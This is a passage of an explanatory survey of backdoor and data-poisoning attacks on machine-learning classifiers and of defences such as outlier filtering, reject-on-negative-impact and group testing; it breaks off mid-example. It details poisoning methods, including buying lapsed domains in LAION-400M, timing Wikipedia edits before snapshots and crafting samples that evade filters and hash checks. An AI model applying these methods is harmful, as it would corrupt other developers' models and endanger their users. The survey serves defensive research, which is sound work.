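# Defences against backdoor attacks on training data: outlier detection, reject-on-negative-impact and bagging ensembles

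## How poisoned training data implants a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour learned by a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor may read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when there is a yellow sticker on it. One way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. The attacker adds or alters a small number of samples, and anyone who trains a model on the result builds in the backdoor without knowing it. Defences include removing samples that look unusual, removing samples that lower the model's accuracy, and training many models on different portions of the data and taking a majority vote.

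### The threat model

Before training, the attacker chooses a trigger and a target class, which is the label that triggered inputs are meant to receive, and places some poisoned samples in the training set. The victim trains the model as usual, tests it on ordinary data, finds nothing wrong and deploys it. Later, the attacker presents an input that carries the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. For example, 50 poisoned samples among 50,000 give a rate of 0.1%.

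Experiments differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the victim's data and can add only a few samples, for instance as an insider on a data-collection team. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model's architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most developers use the same standard ones.

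### How an attacker gets samples into the training set

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes passive and active ways for outsiders to get corrupted data into a training set. A passive attacker puts the data on the web and waits for a crawler to collect it. An active attacker sends it directly to the people or systems gathering data, which anyone can do by sending messages to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from its users.

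An attacker who waits for a crawler cannot know which pages it will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to avoid this uncertainty. Large image collections often circulate as lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images themselves raises problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Developers download the images from these addresses, perhaps years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and anyone can buy them and serve different images at the same addresses. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the entries, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60. The attacker cannot change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. To see whether anyone still downloaded images from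 such old lists, Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains from ten data sets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method, because editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots, and the snapshot process went through articles in a fixed, documented order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor quickly removes it from the live page. They conservatively estimated that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable to this attack, but added that rate limits and bans on offending addresses would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

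They searched two image data sets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) does list real cases of poisoning, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users. But that was open vandalism and involved no trigger.

Six of the data sets now publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all, so that a downloader can discard any image that differs from the original. This check can discard much of a data set. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to change its hash. A general crawl of the web has no trusted originals to compare with, so some poisoned samples may reach training.

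### Why training learns the trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks with an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly when trained on clean data. They then copied random training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label to a digit of their choice and added the copies to the training set. They did this for all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. On ordinary digits, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's. On digits with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time.

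The same attack worked on photographs of American road signs. Gu and colleagues added an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to stop signs in the training images and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The networks then classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. In the worst of the three cases, average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1%, close to the clean network's 90.0%. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a victim might have noticed by checking each class separately.

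To see why training produces this result, take the road signs again. Training searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label, n is the number of samples, and L is the loss, which is large when the model gives yᵢ a low probability. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, and the samples that the model currently gets wrong affect them most.

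Early in training, a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" has a high loss, because the red octagon and the lettering indicate "stop". The model could reduce this loss by linking red octagons to speed limits, but that would raise the loss on every clean stop sign. Linking the yellow square to "speed limit" lowers the loss on every poisoned sample without raising it elsewhere, because the square occurs in all the poisoned samples and, if the attacker has chosen well, in no clean one. (Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner they used was dark in all the clean digits.) During training, the link must become strong enough to outweigh a complete, legible stop sign, so it also overrides new stop signs that carry the square. Without the square, this part of the network has no effect, and the model passes its tests.

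Consistent with this account, Gu and colleagues found groups of units in the last convolutional layer of the road-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. They then multiplied the weights feeding these units by 20 and retrained the network on clean Swedish road signs, as a user might adapt a downloaded model. The amplification lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean ones from 74.9% to 68.3%. The units evidently carried much of the backdoor, and retraining had not removed it.

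*BadNets* does not establish how little poisoned data a backdoor needs. Its attacker is a firm hired to train the victim's model, and in some runs it changed the training settings as well as the data. The lowest poison rate the paper highlights for the digits is 10%. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack by changing only the data, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set, were enough to make the attack very effective.

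### Fainter triggers and correct labels

Anyone who looked at one of these samples would see a stray pattern in the picture and a wrong label beside it. Chen and colleagues set out to hide the pattern. Their blended trigger is a second image laid faintly over the whole of the first:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

where x is the original picture, k the trigger image and α the strength of the blend. The strength need not be the same on both occasions. The attacker can keep α low in the training samples, where someone may inspect them, and raise it at the moment of attack. The researchers tested this on face recognition, with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. As a trigger they used an image of random noise, which at α = 0.2 is hard to notice in a photograph. With 115 poisoned samples at that strength, 97.4% of the faces that carried the noise at α = 0.5 passed for the target person. When they kept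 the test blend down at 0.1, the figure was 1.8%. Accuracy on ordinary faces did not suffer.

The 115 poisoned samples are only about 0.02% of the 600,000 total, but they all carry the same label. The average person in the collection has fewer than 500 images, so the poisoned samples would make up about a fifth of a typical target's class. A defender who examines one class at a time would therefore find a much higher poison rate in the target class than in the dataset as a whole.

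Physical objects can serve as triggers too. With a medium-sized pair of purple sunglasses edited onto the faces, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate of around 90%. In a test with photographs of five people wearing real sunglasses, every photograph of two of them triggered the backdoor after 40 poisoned samples, while some photographs of the other three still failed after 200.

Blending leaves the poisoned images with wrong labels, which can help a defender find them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were visibly mislabelled, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

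A clean-label attack avoids this exposure, because every poisoned sample carries a label that looks correct. The simplest version, which puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, works poorly. The model can reach a low loss on a picture of a bird labelled "bird" without using the trigger, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, Turner and colleagues reached a success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

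Their solution was to make the bird harder for a model to recognise while leaving it a bird to the human eye. One method uses an image generator to move the picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, uses a separately trained classifier to search for the small pixel change that most increases that classifier's loss. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the true label. Because the picture's own features have become unreliable, relying on the trigger is again the easiest way for the model to reduce its loss. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned images was as low as on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high when the trigger was removed. The model had therefore learned to classify these pictures by the trigger and hardly by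 their content.

Clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels on poisoned examples, generally need a higher poison rate and succeed less often than attacks that change labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Fainter triggers require even more poisoned images. Turner and colleagues needed about 300 instead of 75 when they made their corner pattern much fainter. However, the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires only some representative examples of the target class, with no knowledge of the rest of the data.

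### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Some of the best-known tests of poisoning defences did not involve backdoors, so it matters which attack a result refers to. An indiscriminate attack has no trigger and aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. The harm shows up in a test of accuracy on those inputs, and a defence can look for the samples that cause it. A backdoor gives such a defence very little to measure, as the 0.17 points in *BadNets* illustrate. Turner and colleagues note that indiscriminate attacks tend to work on simpler models, such as linear classifiers, because a large neural network can memorise the odd samples without getting worse at the rest.

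Other attackers want a single test input, chosen in advance, to receive the wrong label. One technique, which Goldblum and colleagues describe under the name of feature collision, relies on the latent representation, the vector of internal activations that a network computes for an input. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled image x_b of the class into which the chosen input x_t is to fall, and looks for a poisoned image x that minimises

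‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where f gives the latent representation and β sets the balance between the two terms. A small value of the first term means that the network represents x much like x_t; a small value of the second means that x still looks like x_b to a person. After training on enough such images, the model tends to assign the whole neighbourhood, including x_t, to the attacker's class. Carlini and colleagues also pursued single inputs when they tested whether control over images without captions was enough. They replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and the model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of trials.

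An attack on a single input is as hard to detect from average accuracy as a backdoor. Its poisoned samples don't need to share a visible pattern, however, which may leave a filter with no regularity to detect. It also leaves the test input unchanged, whereas a backdoor attacker changes both the training set and the test input, so a mathematical guarantee against backdoors has to cover both changes.

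### Measuring an attack and a filter

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, this means assigning the input to the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to that class, because classifying them correctly doesn't show that the trigger worked. Chen and colleagues counted a success only if the model gave the target class a probability above 0.85. Because of such differences, a gap of a few percentage points between papers is not always meaningful. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both measures to be high, while a defender tries to lower the attack success rate without losing much clean accuracy.

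Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, recommend that tests of a detector also report its true and false positive rates. For a filter on training data, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples it removes. If Turner and colleagues had deleted the 300 images with the highest loss, the true positive rate would have been about 20% (20 of 100) and the false positive rate about 0.6% (280 of 49,900).

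Because poisoned samples are so rare, a false positive rate that sounds small can still mean that nearly everything the filter removes is clean. Suppose a training set has 50,000 samples, of which 150 are poisoned, and a filter has a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 49,850 clean samples it removes about 2,490. How much of the poison goes with them depends on the true positive rate:

| True positive rate | Poisoned samples removed | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples removed | Poisoned share of everything removed |
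|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 150 | about 2,490 | 0% |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | about 2,490 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 135 | 15 | about 2,490 | 5.1% |
| 100% | 150 | 0 | about 2,490 | 5.7% |

Even with a perfect true positive rate, a reviewer has about 2,600 flagged images to check, about 94% of them clean. The poisoned samples that the filter misses matter more for the model. A filter that finds half the poison leaves 75 samples, the number that made the ordinary backdoor attack very effective on CIFAR-10. Removing most of the poison therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe, and the defender has to retrain it and measure the attack success rate again.

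Chen and colleagues provide a real example of the top row. They tried a filter that averages all the training images and discards the 5% whose pixels differ most from that average. They tested it against two of their attacks, and it removed none of the poisoned samples. One of the attacks blended faint glasses into faces, which left the pixels close to those of an ordinary face.

### Three defences and the attacker who knows them

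Outlier detection removes training samples that differ from the rest on a measure the defender picks, and assumes that poisoned samples stand out on that measure. Reject on negative impact, or RONI, removes a sample if adding it to the training set lowers accuracy on validation data, so it assumes that poisoned samples lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both are forms of data sanitisation, which removes suspicious samples before the final model is trained. Bagging trains many models on random subsamples of the data and predicts by majority vote. It does not try to identify poisoned samples, and assumes only that there are too few of them to change how most of the models vote.

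An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poisoned samples with it in mind, can try to break each of these assumptions. The hash check on downloaded images is one example. Exact hashes reject too many harmless files, so a natural compromise is a perceptual hash, which stays the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could craft poisoned images that keep the perceptual hash of the originals. The looser check might therefore do well against poisoned images made without it in mind but fail against those designed to pass it.

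Clean-label attacks are a similar adaptation, designed to evade a defence in which a human reviews the images with the highest loss. The poisoned images might still be flagged, since the attack deliberately raises their loss, but the reviewer would see that their labels were correct and probably let them through.

A true positive rate of 90% against one published attack therefore depends on that attack as much as on the filter. An attacker who can inspect the filter will look for samples that it misses, and may reduce the rate to 0%. Cinà and colleagues regard attacks with complete knowledge of the system as particularly useful for evaluating defences because they show the worst case, even though few real attackers know so much. Evasion can also require more poisoned samples, as when the fainter corner pattern raised the number of images needed from 75 to about 300. A defence that makes an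 attack harder in this way has some value even if samples get past it, but a test shows this only if it reports both the success rate of the adapted attack and the number of poisoned samples it needed.

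## Rejecting harmful emails from a spam filter's training data

Reject on negative impact (RONI) comes from research on spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed how an outsider could ruin SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, by sending it emails to learn from, and proposed RONI as a defence. Their two attacks push legitimate email into the spam folder without using a trigger, so the results apply to backdoors only indirectly, but they show which kinds of harm RONI can measure.

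### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. For each word w, it compares how often the word occurs in the two groups:

P(w) = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

Here S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain w. A word that has occurred only in spam scores 1, and a word that has occurred only in legitimate email scores 0. A single email should not be enough to produce such an extreme score, so the filter mixes P(w) with a prior value x:

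f(w) = (a·x + n·P(w)) / (a + n)

where n = s + h and a is the weight of the prior. The more emails contain the word, the less the prior counts.

To classify a new email, SpamBayes takes the words with the most informative scores and combines them into one score using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical tests. Two thresholds on this score divide messages into legitimate, unsure and spam. Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate email, because the user either has to search another folder for it or gets an inbox full of unsorted messages.

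The filter scores each word separately, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who wants messages blocked can therefore add more words to an attack email without weakening the attack.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

The attackers in these experiments can write anything in the body of an email but have little control over its headers. The victim correctly labels all of the attackers' emails as spam.

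In the dictionary attack, each email contains an entire dictionary. Training the filter on these emails raises the spam score of every word in the dictionary, and the scores of rarer words rise most. For example, with x = 0.5 and a = 1, a project name that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails has a score of 0.02. After 101 attack emails, the name occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score is 0.83. The score of a more common word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, only rises from 0.04 to 0.19.

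Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around mail from the energy company Enron. They compared an English dictionary of 98,568 words with a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With attack emails making up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The 1% poison rate understates the attack's size, because the attack emails were very long. At 2%, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other emails together, so a defender who checked message length would almost certainly notice them.

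The focused attack targets one future email. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid may send the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and employees. The filter then learns to treat those words as signs of spam. In a test with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails, the attacker changed the classification of 60% of the target emails after guessing only 30% of their words. The spam scores of the guessed words rise sharply. The scores of the words the attacker misses fall only slightly, because the attack emails add to the number of spam emails without containing those words, so wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack.

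### The RONI algorithm and its first test

RONI tests each candidate email q before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50 messages at random from the emails available for training.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus q.
3. Count the errors that each filter makes on V.
4. Do this five times and average the change in errors.
5. Discard q if the average increase exceeds a threshold.

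In symbols, the impact of q is

I(q) = (1/5) Σ [errors(Tᵢ + q, Vᵢ) − errors(Tᵢ, Vᵢ)]

The training sets are small because one email among 21 can change a filter noticeably, while one among 10,000 rarely does. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for giving no rule for drawing these subsets, since the choice affects both how many bad samples a test finds and how many of the samples it flags are actually bad.

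Nelson and colleagues applied the test to 120 ordinary spam messages and to 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these two values would reject all the attack emails and none of the ordinary spam.

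Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that this experiment was preliminary. They tested the threshold on the same emails that had produced the gap between 4.4 and 6.8. The candidates included no legitimate email, so the test could not show how often RONI would reject it. They also tried a defence that keeps all the training emails and adjusts the filter's two thresholds to the poisoned data. No legitimate email landed in the spam folder, but nearly all spam was classified as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

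RONI failed against focused attack emails because it could not tell them from ordinary spam. A focused email raises the scores of words in one message that has not arrived yet. The validation set may contain few of those words, so the number of errors hardly changes. Dictionary emails have a larger effect because they raise the scores of words that occur everywhere, including in the validation messages.

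### A larger test with a calibrated threshold

Two years later, in *The security of machine learning*, much the same team (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) replaced the hand-picked threshold with one calculated from the data. They set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages and measured how much each one changed the filter's accuracy. They rejected a candidate email if its effect on accuracy for either legitimate email or spam was more than three standard deviations worse than the median of this group. They also used larger samples, with 100 messages for training and 100 for validation.

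RONI again rejected every dictionary email. At a poison rate of 1%, the Usenet attack reduced the undefended filter's accuracy on legitimate email to 47%, and RONI raised it to 95%. This time, however, RONI also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. In an inbox of 1,000 messages with 10 attack emails, it would discard about 30 ordinary messages along with the 10 attack emails. Losing these messages did little harm in this case. Without any attack, RONI lowered accuracy on legitimate email from 97% to 95% but raised accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%, perhaps because training on some ordinary emails makes the filter less accurate.

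The focused attack mostly survived. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The following figures are averages over 35 attacks, again at a poison rate of 1%:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target classified as legitimate, no defence | Target classified as legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
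| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Attack emails are easiest for RONI to detect when the attacker knows the whole target email, because they then share more words with the validation messages. Even then, the filter failed to classify about four in five target emails as legitimate.

### Why a backdoor sample passes the test

A backdoor sample escapes for the same reason as a focused email, and more completely. Imagine an attacker who wants spam containing the made-up word "qzv" to reach the inbox. The attacker copies an ordinary legitimate email, adds "qzv" and gets the copy into the training set with the label "legitimate". (Nelson and colleagues did not allow their attackers this label, and noted that it would enable more powerful attacks.)

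If the filter trained on 20 messages makes 8 errors on the 50 validation messages, and adding the original email would raise this to 9, then adding the poisoned copy also gives 9, because the copy affects the score of every ordinary word as the original does and no validation message contains "qzv". RONI therefore measures an impact of one error, while some ordinary spam adds more than four. But the copy also lowers the score of "qzv" from 0.5, the neutral value for an unknown word, to 0.25. After a hundred such emails the score is about 0.005, and a spammer who has planted enough of these words can add them to any message to lower its score.

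RONI could measure the damage if some of the validation spam contained the trigger "qzv". But a defender who knew the trigger would not need RONI, because they could search the training data for it.

RONI would have to detect a single poisoned sample's share of the loss in clean accuracy, and in neural networks and other image classifiers that loss is small even when all the poisoned samples act together. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor attacks on several types of classifier. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, clean accuracy never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points, and the attack success rate was extremely high throughout. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with a poison rate of 20%, and the attack success rate was still above 99%.

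That study did not test RONI. Researchers do not seem to have published any test of a RONI-style filter on backdoors in 2025 or 2026, so the case against it rests on how the method works and on its failures against other attacks that leave overall accuracy unchanged.

### Samples that do harm only in combination

Even with better validation data, RONI would still test samples one at a time, so an attacker could spread the harm over many samples, each nearly harmless on its own.

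Suciu and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed an attack called StingRay to get past RONI. One version aims to get a malicious Android app past a malware detector. The attacker collects harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and gives each of them about ten of its features, such as the permissions it requests, with different features going to different apps. The detector trains on them as harmless apps and gradually learns to treat the whole combination of features as harmless. Before using a sample, the attacker in effect runs RONI's test on it, estimating its negative impact on a copy of the training data and discarding it if the impact is too high.

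Like the focused attack, StingRay targets one input chosen in advance and uses no trigger. It succeeded in half of its attempts against the malware detector, using an average of 77 poisoned apps, and the detector kept 99% of its normal performance.

RONI reversed none of these attacks. Suciu and colleagues therefore developed a targeted variant, tRONI, which measures a sample's effect on the attacked input alone. The defender supplies that input, t, and its correct label. The algorithm draws several small subsets of the training data, keeping only those on which a newly trained classifier gets t right. It adds the candidate sample to each subset, retrains, and rejects the candidate if the share of new classifiers that get t wrong exceeds a threshold. After going through the whole training set, it starts again with a lower threshold, so that it removes the samples with the most obvious impact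 first and the subtler ones later.

They tested both methods on four systems: an image classifier, the malware detector, a program that uses Twitter posts to predict which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, and one that predicts data breaches at companies.

| System | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Of these, repaired by RONI | Repaired by tRONI | Performance kept after tRONI |
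|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70% | too costly to run | too costly to run | – |
| Malware | 50% | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Exploits | 6% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Data breaches | 34% | timed out | 20% | 96% |

The 40% for exploits is less impressive than it looks, because the attack had worked only 6% of the time to begin with and the repair reduced the predictor's performance by a third. The attack rarely worked because the attacker could change the Twitter posts but not the other data about a vulnerability. The malware results cover only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI finished in time.

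Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned samples but also more clean ones. An attacker can respond by making samples with an even smaller impact, though the attack then needs more of them. Suciu and colleagues observed both effects and concluded that it is hard to manually set a threshold that gives adequate protection.

tRONI requires the attacker's target input, so a defender can use it only after discovering an attack. In principle, a defender who has caught one input containing a backdoor trigger could supply it as t, and the test would then measure the behaviour that the attacker planted. The study did not test this, and a backdoor built up from many weak samples would probably evade tRONI, as StingRay did. Later methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training samples also start from a known failure.

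### The cost of retraining

RONI and tRONI both train at least one new classifier for every sample, which is inconvenient for a spam filter and quickly becomes prohibitive for neural networks. Barreno and colleagues found that RONI lengthened a spam filter's training about a hundredfold, although they had not optimised their program and the work is easy to divide among several machines. The image classifier in the StingRay experiments would have required more than 50,000 trainings for each threshold. At one minute per training, that would take about five weeks, and tRONI goes through several thresholds.

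Small subsets make each training run faster, but a neural network trained on 20 images has learned almost nothing. The effect of adding one more image to that network is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a network trained on 50,000. Larger subsets give a more realistic network but make the effect of a single sample harder to detect.

### Testing samples in groups

Testing samples in groups requires fewer training runs and reveals the combined harm of several samples. It works only if each group tends to be mostly poisoned or mostly clean. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed grouping samples by provenance, a record of where each one came from, such as a sensor, a user account or a device's software version. If samples are grouped by sensor, an attacker who controls two of twelve sensors can poison only two groups.

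For each group, their method trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the group. If the second model does better on a small set of trusted samples, the method removes the group. The number of training runs depends on the number of groups, not on how many samples each contains.

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for defenders who have no trusted data. It randomly splits every group into a training half and an evaluation half, and leaves out both halves of a group when testing it. To show why, they simulated 200 clean points on a line, with the true boundary between two classes at 0, and added 30 poisoned points from one source. Training on the poisoned data moved the boundary to 2.84. Removing the source only from the training data brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the poisoned points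 in the evaluation data now counted as errors. When they removed the source from the evaluation data too, measured accuracy rose to 93%.

The main experiments compared the version of group testing that uses trusted data with RONI, using the calibrated threshold. The attacks aimed to lower the overall accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. With ten data points from each device and a fifth of the devices compromised, accuracy without a defence was about 50%, no better than guessing. RONI raised it to 51% and group testing to 75%, while removing all the poison would have given 90%. RONI did better when each device contributed 50 points and a tenth of the devices were compromised. It reached 89.0%, while group testing left accuracy at 83.4%, below the undefended model's 85.8%. Each time group testing wrongly rejects a device, it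 loses all of that device's data.

In these tests, compromised devices sent only poisoned data, which suits the method. A careful attacker would mix poisoned samples with useful clean ones, so that removing the group loses about as much accuracy as it gains. Several devices could also collude. If two of them supply the same poison, removing either one leaves the other's effect in place, so the method may miss both. Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion to future work. If images crawled from the web are grouped by domain, an attacker could buy many lapsed domains and spread the poison across as many groups.

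Group testing still depends on accuracy, so it does not solve the problem with backdoors. In one experiment, the method needed about 280 trusted samples to come close to perfect detection. The backdoors in *BadNets* raised the error rate on ordinary digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, which is about half an error on 280 samples. Even if a group contained every poisoned sample in the training set, the difference between the two models would be mostly due to chance.

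### Rejecting whole models in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train models on their own data and send these local models to a server, which combines them into a global model and repeats the process. The server never receives the training samples, so it has nothing to filter except the models. Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted RONI to this setting. The server combines the local models once with a given device's model and once without it, and compares the results on a small validation set:

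impact = E(with) − E(without)

where E is the error rate. It then discards the c models with the highest impact, where c is the largest number of devices that the defender thinks an attacker might control. A second version replaces the error rate with the loss. Neither needs any retraining, since the server only has to combine existing models again.

In the experiments an attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices and manipulated their local models to raise the global model's overall error in recognising handwritten digits. The server used one of three rules for combining models that other researchers had designed to withstand dishonest devices. The trimmed mean averages each parameter after dropping the most extreme values, the median takes the middle value, and Krum chooses the single local model that lies closest to its neighbours. These are the global model's error rates when the attack matched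 the rule, together with the best available attack on the median:

| Rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Rejection by error rate | Rejection by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

Rejecting models by loss worked much better than rejecting them by error rate for the trimmed mean and the median. The validation set had only 100 samples, so the error rate could change only in steps of one percentage point, and a single device among 100 often has a smaller effect than that. The loss also reflects changes in the model's confidence that do not alter any answer. Rejecting by error rate even made results worse for the median. The server always discards c models, and when the measurement is this coarse, many of them may come from honest devices.

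With Krum, neither version came close to restoring the original error rate, probably because Krum uses just one local model. If the attacker submits several similar harmful models and the server leaves out the one Krum chose, Krum can pick another and the error rate stays the same. Each model then seems harmless on its own, much like the samples in StingRay.

Fang and colleagues note that their work covers only attacks on overall accuracy, so they did not test backdoors. A backdoored local model would have the same advantage as a backdoored email, because the server's validation data contain no trigger either. Measuring loss instead of errors makes the test more sensitive, but only to changes on ordinary inputs.

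### Checking new samples without retraining

*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) describes a check inspired by RONI for models that learn continuously from incoming data. It takes less computation than RONI because it doesn't require retraining. When a sample arrives, the current model computes the probability of the label that came with it. If this probability is below a threshold β, the model doesn't learn from the sample.

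Collinge and colleagues tested the check on handwritten digits with an attack meant to make a classifier confuse sixes and nines. About a tenth of the incoming samples were poisoned during the attack. Without a defence, the error rate between the two digits rose from 12% to 25%, although the classifier's overall error changed little. With the threshold β set to 0.1, the check prevented the increase entirely and did no harm when there was no attack. Choosing β involves a trade-off, because a high threshold also keeps the model from adapting when the genuine data change. They expect attackers to respond with subtler samples over a longer period.

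The check measures how unexpected a sample is under the current model rather than how much damage training on it does, so it is closer to a loss-based filter than to RONI. That may be an advantage against backdoors. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" would be unexpected under a model that had not yet learned the trigger, even though training on it would barely change accuracy. Collinge and colleagues did not test such samples. The check also needs a model already trained on mostly clean data, which a developer training from scratch on a web crawl does not have.

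## Outlier filters on spam and film-review data

An outlier filter removes training samples that look unusual, whether or not they do measurable harm, so it can catch some samples that RONI would miss. Two related studies tested such filters against attackers who knew how they worked. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do once a filter was in place. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, first released in 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) designed attacks that got past five common filters. Both studies used indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise the error on ordinary inputs, rather than backdoors. They also used linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks.

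### Five ways to score an outlier

Each filter scores every training sample, giving higher scores to more unusual ones. The defender sets a threshold for each class, discards the samples that score above it and trains on the rest. The points that would score below the threshold make up the filter's permitted region.

Koh and colleagues tested five scores. In the table, x is the list of a sample's features, such as its word counts, and y is its label. The centroids μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes, and μ_y is the centroid of class y.

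| Filter | Score | A high score means that the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | ‖x − μ_y‖ | is far from the average of its class |
| Slab | absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) | is far from that average along the line between the two classes |
| Training loss | L(x, y, θ), with θ trained on all the data | does not fit a model trained without any filter |
| Low-rank subspace | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | does not follow the main patterns in the data |
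| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | has few other samples near it |

For the low-rank filter, the columns of V are the few directions that together reproduce the whole data set with an error below 5%. The score is how much of x these directions cannot reproduce.

A small example shows how the first two scores differ. Suppose a spam filter counts only the words "offer" and "meeting". The average spam message contains "offer" 5 times and "meeting" 2 times, so μ₊ = (5, 2). The average legitimate message contains "offer" 2 times and "meeting" 6 times, so μ₋ = (2, 6). The line through these two averages has the direction μ₊ − μ₋ = (3, −4). Now take two messages, both labelled "spam".

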